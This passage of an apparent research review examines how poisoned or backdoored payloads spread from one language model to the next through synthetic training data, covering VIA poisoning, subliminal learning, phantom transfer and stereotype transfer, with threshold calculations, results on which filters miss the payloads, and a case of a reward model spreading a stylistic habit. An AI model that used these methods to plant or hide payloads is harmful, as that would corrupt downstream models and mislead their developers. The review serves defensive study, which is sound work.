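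A simple calculation shows how much dilution the payload can withstand. It uses the infection rates that Liang and colleagues measured over one hop, but the model and its results are illustrative arithmetic and not a published finding. Let s be the share of B's new dataset that the infected model wrote, IR its infection rate, and k the fraction of infected answers that survive B's filters. If the rest of the data is clean, then

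next poisoning rate = s × IR × k.

A's poisoning rate was 2%. If B's is also 2%, B's model meets as much poison as A's did. Assuming that it responds as A's model did, the infection can continue at the same strength. The share of synthetic data needed for this is

s = 2% / (IR × k).

The table applies the formula to the hostile opinion about Donald Trump. The VIA rows use a three-token anchor, and the last row assumes a filter that removes 29.2% of the infected answers.

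| Payload | IR | Synthetic share needed to stay at 2% | Next poisoning rate if s = 5% | Next poisoning rate if s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poison | 0.20% | Not possible | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| VIA, bare payload | 72.44% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| VIA, model-written shell | 22.98% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| VIA, model-written shell, filtered | 22.98% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

The number of ordinary poisoned examples falls tenfold with each generation of models, even when the infected model wrote all of the new training data. If model A's dataset has 100 poisoned examples in 5,000, model B's has 10 and the next model's has one. VIA's bare payload persists if the infected model wrote one in 36 of the new examples.

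The thresholds vary with the payload and its position. For the false value of e, the threshold is 7.0% without a model-written shell and 13.8% with one. An opinion placed at the start of the answer has an infection rate of 1.30% and would fall below 2% in any mixture.

The filtered figure is approximate. The 29.2% comes from a test of shells without similarity matching, while the 22.98% appears to come from a variant that uses it. The filter removed 33.2% in the test of that variant, and using this figure would raise the threshold to 13.0%. The filter also discarded 13.6% of clean answers. If B counts the synthetic share after filtering, those losses lower the 12.3% threshold to 10.2%.

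The formula can also be used to calculate what share of the poisoned answers a filter must remove. If a fifth of B's data comes from the infected model, bringing the poisoning rate below 2% requires removing more than 86% of the answers with a bare payload, or more than 56% of those with a model-written shell. If all of the data comes from that model, the thresholds rise to 97% and 91%.

### Does each model respond as the first did?

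The calculation depends most on the assumption that later models respond to poison as the first one did. Liang and colleagues measured these infection rates at a poisoning rate of 2%, so the calculation is well supported only at that rate. If the infected model wrote 1% of each new dataset, the bare payload's poisoning rate would fall to 0.72% after one hop. If the infection rate fell in proportion, the next two poisoning rates would be 0.26% and 0.10%, and the infection would die out. If the infection rate instead stayed near 72% at any poisoning rate, the poisoning rate would settle at 0.72% and the infection would persist. Liang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for VIA, but again published the results only as a graph.

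At high poisoning rates, the share of a model's answers that contain the payload must level off, because it can't exceed 100%. The next model's poisoning rate therefore can't exceed the share of its training data that the infected model generated. The untargeted advertising attack by Chaudhari and colleagues fits this pattern. The advertisement appeared in 0.5% of the upstream model's training examples, about 69% of its answers, and about 74% of the student model's answers. Gaps in the upstream model's clean data probably enlarged the first increase.

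If a model wrote the payload only as often as it appeared in its training data, its infection rate would equal its poisoning rate. Any clean data would then shrink the infection with each generation, fivefold if the infected model wrote 20% of the next model's training data. VIA avoids this only because its upstream models wrote the payload far more often than it appeared in their training data. That increase is unexplained, and if some detail of the team's training format caused it, the thresholds would not apply to developers who train differently.

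The first model learns from poisoned answers the attacker wrote, with the payload after chosen phrases, but later models learn from a model's imitations of those answers. Some imitations put the payload elsewhere or add a sentence that contradicts it. These errors could weaken the payload with each generation, though a larger number of copies could offset this. Measuring the infection rate at every generation would show which effect is stronger.

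### Mixing data from many models

In epidemiology, the basic reproduction number R0 is the average number of new infections that one case causes in a population with no immunity. An outbreak can grow only if R0 is above 1. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, applies the idea to synthetic data, with one population of data collections and another of AI models, each able to contaminate the other:

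R0 = √[β_D × β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D) × (γ_M + μ_M))].

Here β_D is the rate at which contaminated models contaminate data, and β_M the rate at which contaminated data contaminates models. The γ terms are the rates at which developers clean their data or retrain their models, and the μ terms are the rates at which old data and models drop out of use. The square root appears because a contaminated model has to contaminate data before it can affect another model, so a full cycle has two steps.

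Wang's three scenarios give values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63, but these are for model collapse, in which training on synthetic text makes models measurably worse, rather than for a planted payload. Wang counts a data collection as infected when it contains enough synthetic text to cause this, and describes the calibration as illustrative. Any model's output can contribute to model collapse, whereas a planted payload comes only from infected models. If B takes its synthetic data from five models and one of them is infected, s is a fifth of what it would be with a single infected source.

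Above the threshold, contamination in Wang's model levels off, as the poisoning rate does in the calculation above. Within the ranges Wang assumed, R0 depended most on the rate at which developers detect and remove contaminated data.

Adding clean data may not stop every attack on models that are retrained repeatedly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes image generators that retrain on selected examples of their own output while an attacker interferes with the selection. Mixing in a limited amount of real data did not protect the models, and image quality did not fall much, so a developer monitoring only quality would have had little warning. This attack does not rely on a payload copying itself, so the result does not show the rate at which VIA would spread.

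### Traits followed for ten and twenty generations

Two groups have tracked deliberately planted traits over many generations of models, although neither group engineered its traits to spread. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) seeded models with one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, flattery of the user and contempt for humanity. Each model answered open-ended questions about personal decisions, and its answers became the training data for a fresh copy of the original model. A language model scored how strongly each generation showed the trait, from 1 to 100.

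The traits mostly held steady or faded. When the seed dataset was large enough, a mystical, effusive style persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing stronger. Superstitious optimism grew in runs with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. In a version with free-form documents instead of answers, the trait grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 trials. When traits did grow, the writing usually suffered, and one model ended up producing little but emojis.

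The traits grew reliably only under direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and only when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights. When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model each time, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. Continued training could also account for some of the rise in the VIA experiment, so it matters which model each generation started from.

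These results are consistent with VIA's rapid spread. All of the seed examples expressed the trait, so a model that kept it already expressed it about as strongly as its data could teach. In VIA, only 2% of the upstream model's training data was poisoned, so the share of poisoned output could still rise. Roe and colleagues' main experiments also trained each generation entirely on its predecessor's output, so they do not show how much clean data could be mixed in before a trait disappeared.

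Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measure a rate per hop for a trait that leaves no readable trace in the data. They used subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to it. A month earlier, the review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) had suggested investigating whether such traits persist over repeated distillation.

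Vo and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls, and each copy started a separate chain. Each wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining continuations, had it write the next set of numbers, and so on for ten generations. They asked every model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also compared each model's internal activations with those of the original to measure how much of the teacher's shift it had reproduced. The table averages the three chains.

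| Measurement | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions owls, usual system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Mentions owls, empty system prompt | 80.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Internal shift, relative to the teacher | 100% | about 75% | 57.5% |

The untouched model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the large loss at the first hop, each generation mentioned owls about 90% as often as the previous one, on average. The loss per hop fell from about 14% in the first half of the chain to 7% in the second. The data fit either a slow decline to zero or a decline that levels off above zero.

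Whether the trait was visible depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. All the students had trained with Qwen's default prompt. When the team replaced it with an empty one, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, though their activations were still shifted toward the teacher's. Adding that shift to the original model's activations, at the highest strength in the team's main results, made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers even with the empty prompt. A developer who tested such a model without its training prompt could wrongly conclude that the trait was gone.

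Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because the filter kept most of their teachers' output, so the 90% figure describes favourable cases. Eight teachers trained the same way all mentioned owls in every test, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A fourth chain, whose teacher had answered mostly in words, did not pass on the trait. Two teachers with larger adapters (the small sets of added weights that were trained) wrote the trait openly into 72% to 83% of their answers. The filter could detect these open mentions and removed most of those answers, and the two teachers' students mentioned owls in 1.7% and 0% of tests.

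The threshold formula does not describe the chains that succeeded. Their filtered data contained no infected examples, so the formula would predict no spread. However, subliminal learning generally requires the teacher and student to share a base model, as every generation in these chains did. Whether the trait would survive a change of base model or mixing with other data has not been tested.

Triggered backdoors may behave differently. A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that follows one across two or more hops from teacher to student. Sumit and colleagues, like Mansurov and colleagues, compared teachers only with their direct students. The owl chains are a poor guide to how a backdoor would behave at a second hop, because in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments number sequences passed on knowledge of test questions but not the refusal backdoor.

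## Tests of whether filters catch the payload

How far an infection spreads depends partly on how many infected answers a developer removes before training. Liang and colleagues tested VIA against a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives a token a probability of p, the token's perplexity is 1/p, so a token with a 50% chance scores 2 and one with a 1% chance scores 100.

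### A sliding window over perplexity

If a hostile remark about a politician appears in the middle of a travel plan, perplexity should jump where the remark begins. But Chaudhari and colleagues' filter measured average perplexity over the whole answer, which one improbable token hardly changes. Liang and colleagues' detector instead averages perplexity over a sliding window of a few tokens and flags the text if any window's average exceeds a fixed threshold.

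Suppose every token in a 500-token answer scores 2, except the first token of the payload, which scores 100. The average is 2.2 over the whole answer, 35 over a three-token window that includes the high-scoring token, and 16 over a seven-token window that includes it.

The table shows the share of examples that the detector flagged. This share is the recall for poisoned examples and the false positive rate for clean ones.

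| Examples | 3-token window | 5-token window | 7-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload at a random point | 87.2% | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| Payload after an anchor | 45.6% | 42.8% | 19.6% |
| The same, with a model-written shell | 29.2% | 30.0% | 11.6% |
| Payload after an anchor, in similar answers | 49.2% | 39.2% | 16.4% |
| The same, with a model-written shell | 33.2% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Clean examples | 13.6% | 14.0% | 4.8% |

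With the three-token window, the detector caught most payloads inserted at random points, where they often interrupt another sentence. It missed more than half of those placed after anchors and about 70% of those with shells. All the percentages are multiples of 0.4%, which is consistent with 250 clean and 250 poisoned examples. At that sample size, sampling error is up to about six points either way, so the effect of choosing similar answers could be chance.

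### What the detector does at a 2% poisoning rate

A filter's precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned. Liang and colleagues report a precision of 86.5% for payloads at random points and 68.2% for payloads with shells. These figures hold only if half of all the examples are poisoned. In general, with a poisoning rate ρ, a recall R and a false positive rate F,

precision = ρR / (ρR + (1 − ρ)F).

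The earlier selection formula gives the poisoning rate after the developer deletes every flagged example. The filter keeps a share 1 − R of the poisoned examples and a share 1 − F of the clean ones.

The next table applies the three-token results to a training set like A's, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,000.

| Placement | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision | Poisoning rate after deletion |
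|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 87 | 666 | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| After an anchor | 46 | 666 | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| After an anchor, with a shell | 29 | 666 | 4.2% | 1.6% |

Against shells, A would discard 666 good examples to reduce the poisoning rate from 2% to 1.6%. Even a rate of 0.3% may not be safe, since Chaudhari and colleagues planted their advertisement with 0.25%, although their attack works differently.

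The detector is more useful for choosing which examples a person should read. A reviewer who looked at 50 flagged examples would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one shelled payload, compared with 64% for 50 random examples.

Liang and colleagues ran the detector on A's training examples, not on the answers that B collects, where the poison is far more common. In the variant with similar answers and a shell, 22.98% of answers carried the hostile opinion. If the detector's recall and false positive rate were the same on those answers, its precision would be 42%. Deleting the flagged answers would still leave an infection rate of 18.7%. The recall might well change, because A writes the payload and the surrounding text together, whereas the attacker inserted the payload into finished text.

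### Filters that nobody ran on VIA's payloads in the original study

Liang and colleagues classify the spread of poison through synthetic data as currently "unpatchable", which is a strong conclusion to draw from testing one detector. They did not test counting repeated strings, removing duplicates, asking another language model to judge each answer, or selecting answers with a reward model.

The simplest test is to count repeated phrases and names. The three-token anchor put the hostile opinion into about 3,620 of every 5,000 answers, and the attacker used only three wordings, so at least one wording would appear more than 1,200 times. Even at the lowest infection rate among the shelled payloads, 14.48%, 724 answers would be infected and at least 242 would contain the same sentence. At most 0.24% of the prompts in Tulu-3 concerned a poisoned topic, so a clean model would be expected to mention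 the politician in about a dozen answers at most. A developer who listed the most frequent eight-word strings, or compared the frequency of names with that in a clean dataset, would very likely see the payload near the top.

Draganov and colleagues tested a filter of this type, though not on VIA. It compares how often each word appears in a suspect dataset and a reference dataset. The filter caught every example in which an ordinary backdoor had left a rare word, and it flagged no clean examples. VIA's sentences consist of common words, so they are harder to detect by counting single words than by counting whole phrases.

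Removing duplicates would help less if the developer compared whole answers, because infected answers share only one sentence. Comparing passages would work much like counting strings.

A judge might object to a remark about a politician in a travel plan. However, Chaudhari and colleagues' advertisements got past a judge after they were rewritten to pass a similar one.

A reward model is trained to score answers by how much people would like them. A developer can sample several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model always prefers a clean answer, and B samples four answers per prompt. An infected answer gets through only when all four are infected. If each answer is infected independently, an infection rate of 72.44% falls to 27.5%, because 0.7244⁴ ≈ 0.275. A rate of 22.98% falls to 0.3%. This selection would therefore do little against the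 most infectious versions of VIA, which are also the easiest to find by counting.

### Infection against concealment

A payload that spreads through a model's own text has to appear in many answers, which makes it easier to find. Liang and colleagues used a 2% poisoning rate. To keep that rate steady, a model that writes a fifth of the next training set must put the payload into 10% of its answers, so a developer who looked at 1,000 of them would find about 100 copies. If the model writes all of the next training set, the payload needs to appear in only 2% of its answers, or about 20 per 1,000.

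This argument is weaker if a payload can persist at a much lower rate. Chaudhari and colleagues' targeted attack needed only 25 poisoned examples, which are easier to overlook. But the advertisements it produced were concentrated in summaries of product reviews, where they would again be easy to notice.

An attacker could also vary the payload's wording. Liang and colleagues tested only three wordings, but their lower infection rates with model-written shells suggest that variation may also reduce the payload's spread. Chaudhari and colleagues did spread a bias that has no fixed sentence, setting every poem in the United States, but only on a task that B's prompts included. Even if a claim is reworded, a developer can count how often unrelated answers mention its subject.

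### Traits hidden in number sequences

Some payloads have no subject whose mentions a filter could count. The owl preference in Vo and colleagues' chains passed from model to model by subliminal learning, which Cloud and others described in a 2025 preprint and published in *Nature* in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that the teachers in the original experiments got their traits from fine-tuning or a system prompt, and wrote code and reasoning as well as number sequences. For comparison, a second student trained on data from a model without the trait.

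For number sequences, a format filter like the one in Vo and colleagues' chains can remove every word, as in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Code needs a different filter because it can contain ordinary words. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes removing every sample that contained the word "cat" and then having another language model look for subtler references. The preference for cats still reached the student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new tasks, so it is not specific to numbers or code.

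These filters fail because they look for references to the trait, while the signal is in the teacher's choice of numbers. At many points in a number sequence, several continuations are equally acceptable, and the trait slightly changes which one the teacher picks. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured this change by comparing each token's probability under system prompts with and without the trait. In about 7,300 sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, the five most affected tokens in each sequence accounted for an average of 67% of the total change. For a teacher that tended to give malicious answers, the figure was 71%. A defender would need to know the trait to look for these tokens.

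Altering the data can remove a payload that inspection misses. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers in the answers, or paraphrasing the data, destroys the signal. It also proposes that teacher and student have to share a base model because the teacher translates its trait into the data through arbitrary features of its own network, and only a student with nearly the same network can translate it back. Draganov and colleagues note that a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored close to zero in the original work. Distilling into a model from a different family therefore seems largely safe from this form of transfer, but many developers distil within one family.

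If a developer trains on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, a trait can still pass through the probabilities after the text is filtered. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined on-policy distillation in a 160-million-parameter model with a teacher that preferred bears. The text mentioned no animals, but the training target included the teacher's probabilities for animal names. Removing 43 animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. To try this, a developer would need to know that the trait concerned animals.

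### Phantom transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data. Their teacher, Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answered the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca with a system prompt that expressed love for one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The prompts also asked for short answers, which left little room for digressions. One answer defines an API as "A software intermediary."

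The team then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for its target. They told a language model how the attack works and what the target was, had it rate each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment, and discarded any answer that scored above zero even once. Students trained on the rest named the target far more often when asked for their favourite leader, religion or country, while students trained on short answers from an unprompted teacher almost never named it.

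Unlike subliminal learning with numbers, this effect transferred across model families. Data from Gemma-3 changed GPT-4.1 and OLMo-2, and in a smaller test, Llama 3.1 named Reagan in 74% of answers and Qwen3 in 96%. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. Gemma 4, the successor to the teacher's family, named Reagan only 6% of the time but Catholicism 38% of the time.

The team applied further defences to the filtered data before training. The table shows the share of answers that named the exact target, averaged over the four targets, for data written by Gemma-3.

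| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of the data | 57% | 60% |
| Word-frequency filter | 56% | 63% |
| Word-frequency filter with clean short answers as the reference | 60% | 61% |
| Judge without knowledge of the attack | 59% | 54% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 52% | 50% |
| Paraphrase of every answer by another model | 39% | 33% |

Draganov and colleagues appear to count random removal, a control, among their 11 defences. Paraphrasing is the only defence in the table with a clear effect. It cut the rate by about a third in GPT-4.1 and almost half in GPT-4.1 mini, more than the "marginal" reduction they describe. Against the pro-Stalin data, it cut GPT-4.1's rate from 33% to 8%. It did not make the data safe, however, since students trained on clean data scored close to zero.

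The fully informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, but the team had already used the same model, with much the same information, to select those examples, so an independent judge might flag more. The judge did catch traces of the target. From the pro-British data, for example, it removed a shopping list that included "Bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "Trash bags". Removing such answers did not stop the attack.

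Four other defences looked for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text, and none stopped the attack on GPT-4.1 mini. A fifth was a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. It sorted examples into five classes with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It still reduced the pro-Stalin effect to zero and roughly halved the pro-Catholic one, so something in the text does distinguish the poison.

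Nobody knows exactly what carries the payload. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from similar training text, so subtle choices of wording and framing point towards the same target in different model families. Consistent with this, a student model trained on 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, named the target more than half the time. When the same number of answers came from less open-ended prompts, the student named it less than 20% of the time.

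The most useful result for a developer in B's position is that the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the size of the dataset, so 2,000 of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 of 10,000. In most of the experiments, the poisoned teacher had written the whole dataset. Mixing in other data should therefore weaken phantom transfer, though adding clean data may not help against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

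The sentiment in these experiments also came from a system prompt that the attacker controlled. To spread like VIA, it would have to pass from the student to a third model without that prompt. The main experiments test only the transfer from teacher to student, so they show that the payload can get past filters, but not that it can replicate. The owl preference in Vo and colleagues' chains did replicate, though it faded.

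### Bias through stories and code

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested whether data that never mentioned a social group could teach a model a stereotype about that group. They fine-tuned a teacher model on about 6,000 pieces of dangerous advice on extreme sports, which made it less likely to refuse. They then gave it a system prompt that stated a stereotype as fact, such as that poor people are lazy, and had it write stories, code and solutions to mathematics problems.

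A keyword filter removed stories that named the group, and a language model removed those that referred to it indirectly. Together they discarded between 10% and 51% of the stories, depending on the model and the stereotype. Two models built to detect harmful content then checked 30,248 of the remaining examples. One flagged 85 and the other 425, mostly for things like violence in horror fiction. Neither flagged any for the planted stereotype.

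To measure bias, Cho and colleagues asked the students questions that did not contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people had committed a crime, so the only correct answer was that nobody can tell. The bias score is the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it, in percentage points. Training on stories raised the targeted group's score by an average of 25.2 points in Llama 3.1, 19.5 in Mistral and 16.4 in OLMo-2. Training on code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points, respectively. These averages use the best training checkpoint for each bias, so they are upper estimates. Training on mathematics had no meaningful effect, perhaps because a correct solution leaves the teacher few choices.

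Data that an ordinary teacher generated with the same stereotype prompts lowered the bias scores, so the misaligned teacher's earlier fine-tuning on dangerous advice was necessary for the increase. Data that the misaligned teacher generated without a stereotype prompt raised the scores by only 4.7 points.

These main results come from students and teachers in the same model family. When Llama wrote the stories, the average increase in bias after three passes through the data fell from 19.3 to 6.6 points in Mistral, and OLMo-2 went from a 13.5-point increase to a 2.7-point decrease. Cho and colleagues stress that Mistral's bias against Muslims still rose by 23.2 points with Llama's data. But that was after the sixth pass, when two of the other three biases had fallen below their starting levels and the average increase was 1.3 points. The published scores for bias against Muslims are also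 consistent with a test of 82 questions, on which 23.2 points is 19 answers. The evidence for transfer between families is therefore much weaker in this study than for phantom transfer.

It is unclear whether monitoring a model's general ability would reveal the attack. Cho and colleagues report that scores on three standard tests changed by about 0.1 percentage points, or a question or two on each test. Changes that small would be surprising after any fine-tuning. If the published figures are fractions rather than percentage points, as their size suggests, Llama lost 12 points on a science test and 9 on school mathematics, which a developer would notice.

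### Screening a whole dataset and testing the finished model

Cho and colleagues also built a detector that looks for a bias across a dataset instead of in single examples. For an example with prompt q and answer r, and a suspected bias b written as a system prompt, it computes

w = log p(r | q, b) − log p(r | q),

which is positive if the bias makes the answer more probable. The detector averages w over the dataset and repeats the calculation with 20 neutral sentences of the same form, such as statements about volcanoes. If the average for the bias is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the 20 neutral averages, the dataset is suspect.

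| Planted stereotype | Biased datasets flagged | Neutral datasets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Race | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Poverty | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Gender | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The detector worked best for the biases that transferred most strongly, which are the ones a developer most needs to find. But the test used only 12 neutral datasets, so a detector with a false positive rate as high as 22% would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The defender also has to guess the bias in advance and score the data with the model that wrote it. When the team scored with a model from another family, clean data set off false alarms. B knows which model wrote its data, so it can score the data with that model if A has published the weights.

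*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes another defence, STIFLE. According to the paper, it identifies and prevents subliminal transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. The tests follow the design of Cloud and others, in which the student starts from the same base model as the teacher.

Developers can also ask a finished model directly about its favourites and loyalties. When Draganov and colleagues did this, another model judged that something was wrong in every evaluation of the standard attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. An automated audit with many-step conversations barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. The team then built a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and direct questions revealed much less. Questions about favourites work only if the tester asks about the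 right thing, and they may also need the system prompt used in training, as they did when Vo and colleagues tested for a preference for owls.

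## Evidence from deployed models and real data pipelines

A limited search of news reports, incident records and research papers up to late 2026 found no reported case of a planted payload passing from one model to another through training data. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders can rarely see what a model learned from. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, write that OpenAI and many other developers will not give precise details of their training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, write that there is no public record of what commercial crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, fetch or store. Someone who found the same odd claim in two models would struggle to tell whether the second had learned it from the first or both had learned it from the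 same web page.

If a popular assistant inserted a hostile remark about a politician into 72% of its answers, as one of the VIA models did, users would soon complain. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence against attacks of that strength on widely used models, but very little evidence against subtler payloads, such as a brand recommendation in one answer out of 500 or a preference hidden in number sequences.

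### How little poison the first model needs

A chain starts with one poisoned model, and poisoning one may take very few documents. To find out how many, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger of these trained on far more clean data. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, got about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter.

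Each poisoned document contained the opening of a real text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. With 250 poisoned documents, it worked at every model size, even though the poison's share of the training text was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

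| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, and treated an increase of 50 as visible damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was about 240 in the smallest of the four model sizes and roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. The attack failed with 100 documents.

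Like other ordinary backdoors, this one could not start a chain by itself, because clean queries would not activate it. If a few prompts did contain the trigger, the answers would be random tokens, which even a crude perplexity filter should catch. The study therefore shows how little effort an attacker might need to compromise an upstream model, but it does not establish how much effort a compromise that spreads would take.

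The number of poisoned examples needed may be quite different for an infectious payload. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They increased the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But none of the added data contained the trigger, so it did not teach the model to ignore the trigger. When a payload has no trigger, every clean answer trains the model to leave the payload out. This may be why Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for phantom transfer, which depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the size of the dataset.

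VIA resembles the second case more than the first. Its upstream models learned from only 80 to 100 poisoned examples, but these were 2% of a small fine-tuning set. The 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data were a share more than 10,000 times smaller. In that data, common anchor phrases would appear in millions of clean passages, nearly all with their normal continuation. An attacker might do better to place VIA examples in a fine-tuning set than on the open web, though Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of infiltrating fine-tuning data is less well studied.

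A small share of false claims in training data can affect a model even without a trigger. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes a January 2025 study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a dataset's tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to spread harmful medical errors. That share is about six times what sufficed for the gibberish backdoor in the largest model. A downstream developer who collected medical answers from such a model would collect these errors too, which makes this payload a greater threat to the next model than gibberish.

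Two further obstacles could keep the 250 documents from affecting a downstream model. The first is post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They did continue training one model on clean text after planting a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

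The second is getting the documents into the training data. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls this the attacker's main limitation, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. It also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

### Poison that has reached public web archives

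Some people already publish text meant to harm AI models. Zhang and colleagues studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Poison Fountain generates flawed text and code on request, and website owners can redirect crawlers to it. Tarpits such as Nepenthes waste crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages. The operators act openly and aim to damage or obstruct models in general. Poisoning made up only 4.6% of the 3,312 anti-AI actions the team identified on Reddit.

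To find out whether any of this output reaches training data, the team searched Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers build their datasets. They downloaded every archived page from eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, and counted only those whose content they could verify. The counts cover six monthly crawls from January to June 2026.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
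|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |

The 495 Nepenthes documents are not comparable to the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, which all taught the same response to the same trigger. Nepenthes strings words together according to how often they follow one another in a source text, so its pages have no common message for a model to learn. Poison Fountain also writes new material for each request, and 98% of the 2,000 responses the team collected were unique. Training on enough of them might make a model slightly worse at writing code, but they contain no fixed payload for it to copy into its own answers.

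The five addresses with no captures illustrate the obstacle that Anthropic described. One blocked AI crawlers, another loaded its content in a way the archive did not record, and a third returned only error messages. The fourth served ordinary blog pages, and Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, an independent copy of Poison Fountain. Pages in the archive also don't necessarily end up in a training set. Zhang and colleagues found one Nepenthes page, captured in early 2025, in FineWeb, a cleaned dataset made from Common Crawl for training language models. They did not measure how any of this text affected a trained model.

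Their tests of data cleaning are more worrying. Three annotators read 322 Poison Fountain documents and found false facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 68% of them. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the filters from StarCoder2, a public project for training code models, compared with 95.0% of real GitHub code. A trivial change to the punctuation of tarpit pages raised the share that survived cleaning from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check whether a document looks like normal writing or code, and a VIA payload inside a fluent answer also looks normal.

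Six language models judged the documents using the same written criteria as the annotators. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92. A developer who relies on a model to find factual or logical errors in synthetic data may therefore miss many of them.

### A habit that entered OpenAI's synthetic data

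The clearest documented example of a trait entering a developer's synthetic data began by accident. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI described how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Engineers traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

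During reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives scores for its answers. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problem without them. The use of creature words also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them.

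OpenAI then describes a loop in which the model produces answers containing the habit, some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training reinforces the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing the two words. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

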